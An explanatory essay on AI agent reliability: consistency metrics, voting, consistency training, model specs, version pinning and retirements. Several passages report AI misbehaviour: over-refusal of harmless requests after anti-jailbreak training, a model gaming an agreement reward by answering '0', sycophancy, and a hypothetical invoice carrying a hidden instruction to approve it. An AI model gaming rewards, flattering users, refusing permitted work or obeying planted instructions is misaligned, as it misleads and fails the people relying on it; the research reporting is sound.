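The score is 0.82 if both time and money typically vary by 20 per cent of their mean, and 0.37 if they vary by 100 per cent. The calculation uses only successful runs, so an agent that gives up early doesn't distort the score.

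Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average, because an agent could behave well 99 per cent of the time, cause a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent, and still have a good average. They mention an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure. For severe harms, it is more practical to limit what the agent can do, for example by giving it no access to the payment system.

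### Telling hard tasks from erratic agents

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting an agent's average success rate alongside the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

ICC = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

Variance between tasks reflects how much they differ in difficulty for the agent, while variance within tasks reflects how much its results differ when it repeats the same task. An agent that always solves the same 73 per cent of tasks and always fails the others has an ICC of 1, whereas an agent with a 73 per cent chance of solving each task has an ICC of 0.

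Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o got 6.6 per cent right with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.30, so about 70 per cent of the variation in its results came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 got 44.2 per cent right with an ICC of 0.63. The ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

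They argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. That condition is too strict, because the ICC depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. If an agent improves from 90 to 99 per cent on every task, its ICC stays at 0 even though it has become much more dependable.

Their advice on how to divide up test runs is more useful. To estimate average accuracy with 400 runs, they recommend trying 100 tasks four times each instead of 10 tasks 40 times each. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, this cuts the standard error by 68 per cent. A firm testing the invoice agent should collect many old folders and run the agent on each a few times.

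### Changing the conditions during the test

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, test whether an agent behaves the same when the request or its surroundings change but the task does not. They measure how similar the agent's runs are within the original conditions, within the new conditions, and between the two. If runs within each condition are more alike than runs from different conditions, the change has affected the agent's behaviour.

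The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2, each in its own harness, on software repairs, database work and function calls. When they reworded the instructions, the agents' pass-or-fail results usually stayed fairly consistent, scoring between 0.75 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Changes to the agents' environment were more disruptive. In one test, Kimi K2's accuracy fell to 25 per cent when the description of a software fault was moved into a simulated issue tracker that the agent had to search. It still used a similar mix of tools (similarity 0.93), but the order differed more (0.55).

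In another test, Kimi K2's accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent when it had to work with XML instead of JSON, because it produced XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags. A consistency target that covers only rewordings would miss this kind of failure. The invoice agent's tests should include a bank export with reordered columns or a different date format.

Raj and colleagues also looked at when runs diverged. Early differences are often harmless, because an agent can gather information in any order, but late ones suggest the agent is still unsure how to finish. In the software repairs, most differences came early. In the database work, Kimi K2's runs were still diverging while it combined its results, so the researchers recommend adding checks near the end of such jobs. The reconciliation has a similar final stage, when the agent turns its matches into flags.

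Their main statistical test for output checks whether agreement is perfect, which a single disagreement is enough to disprove. A more useful test for users would check whether agreement is above a chosen level, such as 95 per cent.

### Taking a majority vote

If an agent usually gets an answer right but sometimes slips, the harness can run it several times and keep the most common answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each run is independently right 80 per cent of the time. A vote of five is right when at least three runs are right:

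(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

The same calculation for an agent that is right 40 per cent of the time gives 0.32.

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a vote of five is right | Chance that two single runs agree | Chance that two votes of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 68% | 89% |
| 40% | 32% | 52% | 57% |

Voting makes both agents more consistent, but it makes the weaker one wrong more often. Someone who measured only agreement would count voting as an improvement for both.

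With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40 per cent of runs give the right answer and the rest divide evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer will win almost any large vote. Voting tends to fail when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems it examined. It also tested two ways to predict which problems suit voting that need little compute, agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about each token, but neither worked.

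For the invoices, the harness should take a separate vote on each line, because two whole spreadsheets will rarely match. Suppose there are 40 lines and each is independently right 99 per cent of the time. A single run gets the whole spreadsheet right 67 per cent of the time, and voting on each line across three runs raises that to nearly 99 per cent. The vote can't correct mistakes that every run makes, such as skipping sideways scans. It also hides disagreement unless the harness reports it, so the spreadsheet should mark any line on which the runs were split for the bookkeeper to check.

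Voting doesn't suit actions with side effects. If five runs each pay a supplier, the supplier gets five payments, and a later vote can't undo the extra ones. Runs can also change each other's files. The harness can avoid both problems by giving each run its own copy of the files and no ability to make payments, holding a vote on the proposed plans, and carrying out the winning plan once.

A vote of five also costs about five times as much as a single run. If all five run at the same time, the bookkeeper has to wait for the slowest, which may take too long when she has half an hour before the payments go out.

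### Training a model to agree with itself

Voting requires extra runs every time. Training for consistency instead changes the model's weights so that separate runs, or answers to different wordings of the same prompt, agree more often.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, describes such a method for systems that look up documents before answering. For each training question, it works as follows:

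1. A larger language model writes six versions of the question with the same meaning.
2. The system looks up documents for each version, and the model in training writes four answers to it, which makes 24 answers in all.
3. The software gives each answer a reward based on how many words and short phrases it shares with answers to the other versions. To save computing, it compares each answer with only three others.
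4. It compares each reward with the average for the same version of the question, and adjusts the weights to make the above-average answers more likely.
5. If the right answer is known, the software adds a reward for accuracy. Otherwise, it penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, so that it doesn't settle on an empty answer that fits every question.

The researchers then tested the model, Llama 3.1 8B, on new questions. A language model judged whether Llama's answers to different wordings of the same question conveyed the same information.

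| Question set | Right answers used in training | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short factual questions | Yes | 77.8% to 91.3% | 56% to 77% |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts | Yes | 62.5% to 73.6% | 37% to 45% |
| ELI5, requests for explanations | No | 62.8% to 72.7% | 74% to 78% |
| Natural Questions, with long answers | No | 53.2% to 59.3% | 61% to 59% |

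Part of the gain on TriviaQA comes from how the answers are worded, because only exact matches count as correct in the table. When the researchers accepted any reply that contained the right answer, accuracy rose from 74 to 83 per cent. They suggest that rewarding agreement can improve accuracy because a correct answer tends to recur across wordings and documents, while an invented one tends to change.

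Accuracy fell slightly on Natural Questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can make a model consistently wrong on some questions. They argue that this is better than being wrong in several different ways. That may be true for a company that wants all its customers to get the same answer. But a person who asks twice and gets two different answers has a reason to check, and this training would remove that warning.

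*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind that trains models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. The model first answers a plain question. The researchers then train it to give the same answer when the question comes with a misleading cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong option. After this training, Gemma 3 4B resisted the user's wrong suggestion in 74 per cent of cases, up from 62 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

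They used the same method against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On one test set, the share of attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous, and on one set of these the share it answered fell from 98 to 73 per cent. It had become more consistent partly by treating different requests alike. The researchers expect that adding such harmless requests to the training data would help.

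The method copies whatever the model does with the plain prompt, so it could make a model consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only prompts that the model already handled well.

For agents, the training has to cover whole runs. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs turn by turn. Each pair of actions scores 0 if the two are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. Later turns count for less. A small network learns to predict the total from the conversation so far, and the training rewards the agent for keeping that prediction low.

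They measured variation as the standard deviation of the agent's progress divided by its mean. It fell in seven of eight combinations of model and test set, by as much as 50.5 per cent. In the eighth it rose, partly because the training had reinforced failure. On one task in that combination, the agent failed more often and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. In another combination, runs became more alike but the share of tasks solved on a single attempt fell from 29.7 to 25 per cent. The main tests used small models and only eight tasks each, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

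### When agreement becomes the goal

A model rewarded for giving consistent answers can learn to repeat a nonsensical one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded whenever its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own attempts. It eventually answered "0" to quite different questions. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then gave "0" as its final answer and received the full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found the same pattern in longer training, with the reward for agreement jumping as accuracy collapsed.

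One safeguard is to keep correctness and agreement separate in training. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains agents to act the same way when the descriptions of their tools change. The reward still depends on solving the task, and agreement is a separate training term, so a model can't earn the reward by consistently taking a wrong action.

People can also game a target. A provider could meet a time limit by making the agent stop early, or improve agreement by making it flag every doubtful invoice. Rabanser and colleagues warn that chasing reliability scores without fixing the causes of failure could create a false sense of security. A buyer can make gaming harder by testing on folders the provider hasn't seen, with known answers, and by counting false flags and unopened files along with agreement.

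A consistency target can also remove variety that people need, for example in brainstorming, or when a programmer tests several attempts and keeps one that works. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of working, ten independent runs have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, while ten identical runs still have only 20 per cent. The programmer should keep the final test the same and let the attempts differ.

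### Published standards of behaviour

Nobody can write a numerical target for every situation. AI companies also publish general standards for their models' behaviour, which give users some idea of what to expect in situations nobody has tested. The two best known are Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

Such a standard can consist mainly of fixed rules or rely mainly on the model's judgment. Rules are easier to predict and harder to talk a model out of, and breaches are easier to spot. But a rule can give bad results in unforeseen cases. If the bookkeeper tells her agent to ignore differences under £1, she knows it will do so even when a supplier overcharges by 90p on each of 500 invoices. An agent that uses judgment might notice the pattern and tell her, but it might notice on one Friday and not the next.

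Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, generally favours judgment over rules and explains the rules it does set. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, and sets absolute ones only for a short list of severe harms, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

OpenAI moved further in this direction on October 29, 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*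 (2026), the company also retired much of its detailed style guidance, so users have less published detail about the form of an answer.

Judgment can be predictable if the user shares the values behind it, as the bookkeeper does with a careful colleague. She will have more trouble with borderline cases, and the new Spec may not help her much there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases.

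A published standard also describes a company's aims, which may differ from what its models do. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

Even so, a standard can help a user decide whether something has gone wrong. Under the Spec, models should be truthful about what they have done and what they are unsure of. If an agent built on one of OpenAI's models leaves a dozen invoices unopened and doesn't mention it, the bookkeeper can reasonably treat that as a fault and report it. But the Spec doesn't cover whether a payment that is two pence short counts as a match, so she has to put a rule for that in her own instructions and test whether the agent follows it.

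## Version pinning and updates that keep old behaviour

If the bookkeeper tests whether the agent follows her two-pence rule, the result applies only to the version she tested. Version pinning means asking for one fixed version of a model by name, so that next Friday's run uses the same one.

### Snapshots and aliases

Software that calls a model through an API sends the model's name with each request. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed, usually dated version, or to an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version.

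A model's name doesn't always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, models before the 4.6 generation have dated snapshots and shorter aliases, so claude-opus-4-5 is an alias for claude-opus-4-5-20251101. But claude-opus-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in names with that generation. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a snapshot's name, and releases any updated version under a new name.

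Google makes a weaker promise, saying that its stable models "usually don't change". Its example of a stable model is gemini-3.5-flash, but since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Names ending in "latest" switch to each new release, and Google says it emails developers two weeks beforehand.

OpenAI offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but its *Changelog* lists newer models such as gpt-6.2-astra with no date in the name. The name chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT uses, and OpenAI moved it on October 7 and again on November 24. OpenAI recommends other models for software that a business depends on. The changelog calls chat-latest a "snapshot", although it works as an alias.

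*Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, a developer's complaint on Google's forum, describes an unexpectedly high bill after a model alias was updated. The developer's software sent short classification requests to the alias gemini-flash-latest. Around July 21, 2026, the alias moved to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had higher prices and reasoned before answering by default. About 47,800 requests cost $220 to $250 instead of the budgeted $21. The developer called the switch silent, although Google's policy is to give notice by email, and then pinned a specific version.

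### How long a snapshot lasts

A pin works only while the provider keeps the snapshot running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). The lifetimes below start at the date in the snapshot's name or the release date and end at retirement or rerouting.

| Provider | Notice | Recent lifetimes | Requests after retirement |
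|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | 16 months for the GPT-5 snapshot, which shuts down on December 11, 2026 | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 12 to 25 months for seven models retired in 2026, with a median of 13 | Fail |
| Google's Gemini API | At least 2 weeks for previews, and 2 to 15 weeks for some recent stable models | 17 months for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 weeks for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Often go to a newer model |

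OpenAI can give less notice than the table suggests. On October 14, 2026, it announced that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down three months later, on January 14. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI doesn't say that either applies here.

A model can stop working even before its announced shutdown date. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several developers reported that requests to the model had begun to fail before the date Google had given, October 16, 2026. Some said their applications were offline. The model came back while they were still posting, and one developer guessed that Google had disabled the wrong model.

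These lifetimes are short compared with the time one person needs to learn how an agent behaves. Even after a year of Fridays without a mistake, the agent's failure rate is still very uncertain, and by then a typical Anthropic snapshot is close to retirement. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight Fridays without a mistake would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent.

How a provider retires a model also matters. When Anthropic or OpenAI retires a snapshot, requests for it fail, so the Friday job stops and the bookkeeper knows she has to reconcile the invoices some other way. When Google redirects a model's name to a different model, the job keeps running on the new one. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, 2026. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon,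 released in October, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. Google warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks, which raises the cost.

Google published notices of these changes, but a bookkeeper doesn't read a developer changelog. If her spreadsheet looks normal, she has no reason to think it came from a model nobody has tested on her invoices. If the API reports the name of the model that answered, a developer can make the harness stop when it differs from the name requested.

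### What a pin leaves free

Pinning the model fixes only part of what determines a run.

| Part | Does pinning the model hold it fixed? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, until the snapshot retires |
| Serving code, request routing and safety filters | No |
| Standing instructions, tools and memory | Only if the developer controls them or the agent has its own pinned version |
| Web pages and files the agent reads | No, unless someone saves copies |
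| The user's wording | No |
| Chance in sampling and rounding | No |

Anthropic states that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling code can change while the weights stay the same, and that these changes occasionally have minor effects on behaviour. It tells developers that if a previously stable model starts to behave unexpectedly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. That may be good advice for a company with thousands of runs to compare, but someone who has seen only one odd spreadsheet from a model should first suspect chance variation between runs.

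A change in serving code can alter a pinned model's behaviour even when the change is an improvement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug in how its software encoded images for them, without changing the models' names. An agent that reads scanned invoices might have read some of them differently after the fix, even if its developer had pinned the model.

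The harness can change even when the model is pinned. On October 30, OpenAI changed how its hosted agents shorten long conversations to fit the model's limits. They now do this in the background by default, which OpenAI warned may use more tokens. Developers can restore the old behaviour with one setting, which is a fair way to change a default. But a developer who pinned the model and never read the notice could still be charged a different amount.

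Some providers give the whole agent a version. Google's Antigravity agent, which can write code and handle files, has dated releases that include its built-in tools. The May 2026 release edited a file by rewriting all of it, whereas the September release could replace selected lines. Pinning the May version would have preserved the old behaviour only briefly, because Google scheduled that version to shut down on October 5, 18 days after the September release.

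### The withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

A developer chooses a model by name in code, while someone using a consumer app can at most choose from a menu set by the provider.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours after many paying customers objected. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move important uses, such as developing creative ideas, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's manner.

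The second withdrawal gave most users 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that gives large organisations temporary access to some older models. The dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API remain available until January 2027, 11 months after ordinary ChatGPT users lost the model.

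Those users couldn't have got exactly the same behaviour back by moving to the API. The two remaining snapshots date from August and November 2024, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's GPT-4o after that, including in the April 2025 update that it withdrew because it made the model sycophantic. The API also lacks ChatGPT's standing instructions and its memory of the user.

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by low use. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure also probably understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

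VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. If the critic is right, some users wanted to preserve the behaviour that most needed to change. That would be a reason to replace the model, but not to replace it overnight, which left people no time to try the new one on their own work while they could still use the old one.

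### What pinning costs

A pinned model keeps its faults. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice for AI agents to mark it as approved. A newer model may be better at ignoring such instructions, but a company that has pinned an old one doesn't benefit. The provider can filter the old model's inputs, but a fault in the weights remains until the company moves to another version.

Old models also cost the provider money. Each one needs its own processors with its weights loaded, and a server can batch requests only if they are for the same model. When few people use a model, its batches are small and each reply costs more. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, also to save capacity. It said the models weren't deprecated, but six weeks later it announced that it would reroute requests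 for two of them. OpenAI says customers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model shuts down, but a bookkeeper wouldn't pay for that the way a large bank might.

The change is also larger when the pin ends. OpenAI recommends replacing the GPT-4o snapshots with GPT-6 Luna, so a company still using the August 2024 version will face more than two years of changes at once. Even a smaller update can require work. According to Anthropic's migration guide, developers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, had to change some tool names, remove any use of an "undo" command, and handle a new signal that the model had refused a request. Anthropic also told them to review their prompts, because the new model wrote more concisely and needed more explicit direction. If the bookkeeper had told a wordy old model to "keep the note very short",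 the new one might leave out the list of files it couldn't open.

One large change can be easier to handle than several small ones. Someone who updates every two months has to relearn how the agent behaves six times a year, and some of what they learn will be out of date before it is useful. Someone who pins a version relearns this only about once a year, but the changes arrive together, which makes it harder to trace each one to a cause. Fewer changes are probably better for the bookkeeper, who learns from one run a week, provided that she can test the new version before the old one is withdrawn.

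### Keeping a copy of the weights

A company that downloads a model with public weights can choose when to update, and no provider can retire its copy. The company can also rerun an old folder with the same model years later, which matters to an auditor.

Gao and colleagues found that a hosted copy of a model may not behave like the published weights, so the company gets this control only if it runs the model itself or can check whoever does. On its own servers, the company also has to keep the serving software and its settings unchanged, since an update to either can change some outputs. It may eventually need to replace the hardware, which can also change some outputs.

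Public weights don't solve the other problems. A model that misreads sideways scans will keep misreading them, and nobody will send a fix. Rewording a request can still change the result. The bank can still rename a column, and the tax rules the model learned in training go out of date. The company also takes on security updates and maintenance that a provider would otherwise handle, which is a lot of work for a small firm with one weekly job.

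### Updates that keep old successes

An update would disturb people much less if the new version still got everything right that the old one did. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), people learned when to overrule a simulated adviser, which the researchers then replaced with a more accurate one. If the new adviser made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one, the team could do worse despite the improvement.

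They measured this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version of the invoice agent gets 80 of 100 lines right and the new one gets 85. It fixes 12 old mistakes but fails on 7 lines the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 73 | 7 | 80 |
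| Old version wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 73 ÷ 80, or 91 per cent. It can't be calculated from the accuracy figures alone. With the same rise from 80 to 85 per cent, anywhere from 0 to 15 lines could newly fail, giving a score between 100 and 81 per cent. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, about 12 lines would newly fail.

Now suppose the bookkeeper has learned which 20 lines the old agent tends to get wrong, and checks only those. Before the update, she catches every mistake. Afterwards, she checks the same 20 lines, finds that 12 are now right, and corrects the other 8. The agent now makes 15 mistakes instead of 20, but the 7 new ones are on lines she doesn't check, so they reach the payment run.

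It therefore matters which lines newly fail as well as how many. If all seven had been foreign-currency invoices, which she already checked without exception, the update would have done no harm. A provider can't know what each customer checks, so the customer has to do that part of the comparison.

Run-to-run variability complicates the score. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of getting each line right, and someone runs the same version twice. On average, 16 per cent of the lines will be right the first time and wrong the second, so they could be mistaken for new failures. A tester can avoid this by comparing two runs of the old version, then measuring how much more the new version differs from the old. For an agent as steady as GPT-6 Astra was in the desktop tests, under 1 per cent of lines would seem to be new failures by chance, so even one run of each version would be informative.

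Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues found that updated models for predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk often made new mistakes. They proposed a training objective with an extra penalty:

training loss = ordinary error + λ × new error on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version keep more of the old version's successes but may make it somewhat less accurate. A larger λ suits systems whose users rely on what they have learned about them. It isn't needed for a system that nobody has used yet, because no one has formed habits around it.

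Those were classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple and elsewhere, 2024) adapted the idea to language models. It studied small add-ons that companies train to fit a general model to one task. When the researchers replaced the general model with a newer one and retrained the add-on in the same way, some right answers became wrong. They then trained another add-on that learned from both the old and the new model, to keep the old model's right answers where the new one would get them wrong. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced the number of answers that went from right to wrong by up to 40 per cent.

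In the invoice example, a 40 per cent reduction would leave about four of the seven new mistakes. The method also needs access to the weights, and Echterhoff and colleagues tested it on tasks with short runs and checkable answers. An agent can reach the right result in a new way that breaks something else, for example by renaming files, so a compatible update for agents would also have to preserve limits on their actions. The training methods that make an agent's runs more consistent might be adapted to make a new version behave like the old one, with the same danger of preserving the old version's mistakes.

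The retirement pages of OpenAI and Anthropic recommend a replacement for each model but do not estimate how many of the tasks the old model did correctly the replacement will also do correctly, so developers have to measure this themselves. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one developer reports that a retiring Gemini 2.5 model was the only one that did a particular task reliably, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash made up information 90 per cent of the time. This is one person's account of one task, but a newer model with better average scores could easily do worse on a particular task.

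### Moving to a new version

The usual safeguard is a regression test, which runs the old and new versions on the same saved cases to find anything that has got worse. OpenAI advises developers to try representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, delay and cost before switching, and Anthropic advises testing well before the retirement date. A firm testing the invoice agent on its old folders should read the newly failing lines one by one, because an average would hide a new weakness on, say, credit notes.

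Firms have to run the test while the old model is still available. Sixty days contain eight or nine Fridays, far too few to learn much from live work alone, so a firm that hasn't saved its folders may discover the differences only after the switch. Firms should also keep the tests somewhere they control, because OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation tool and told customers to move to another product.

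After the regression test, the firm can run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks. Both receive copies of the Friday folder, but neither can make payments, and the firm uses only the old version's spreadsheet. The bookkeeper gets a short list of the lines where the two spreadsheets differ. This takes two runs a week, but it shows her where the new version behaves differently on her own invoices, which she couldn't learn from a general announcement.

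Providers often release an update to a small share of users first, so that a fault affects fewer people. This can confuse users who move back and forth between versions. The provider can reduce the confusion by keeping each recurring job on one version until a stated date. It should also tell the first users that they have the new version, since otherwise they may mistake its behaviour for random variation.

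A notice helps most if it says which users should expect which changes. In its notice about the image bug, OpenAI named the two models, said that the fix affected image inputs, and recommended that developers rerun their tests. A developer whose agent read only spreadsheets could ignore it. But the entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant announces an improvement in "response style and quality". Someone whose software depends on the format of a reply can't tell from that phrase whether the update might affect it.

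European Union law requires some notice of changes, mainly for consumers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has obliged providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, but this doesn't guarantee a warning before a model's behaviour changes. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a trader must tell the consumer if it changes a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the trader must give reasonable advance notice and let the consumer cancel free of charge within 30 days. The right to cancel doesn't apply if the consumer can keep the unmodified version at no extra cost, so the directive gives companies some reason to leave an old version available.

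The directive would be hard to use against a change in a model, though. A consumer would have to show that the change made the service worse for them, and one person's runs are rarely enough to show that. The bookkeeper's employer is a business, so it generally can't rely on the directive. The employer could ask for similar terms in its contract, such as a named version of the whole agent, a minimum notice period, and a chance to run the replacement on its own old folders before the switch.
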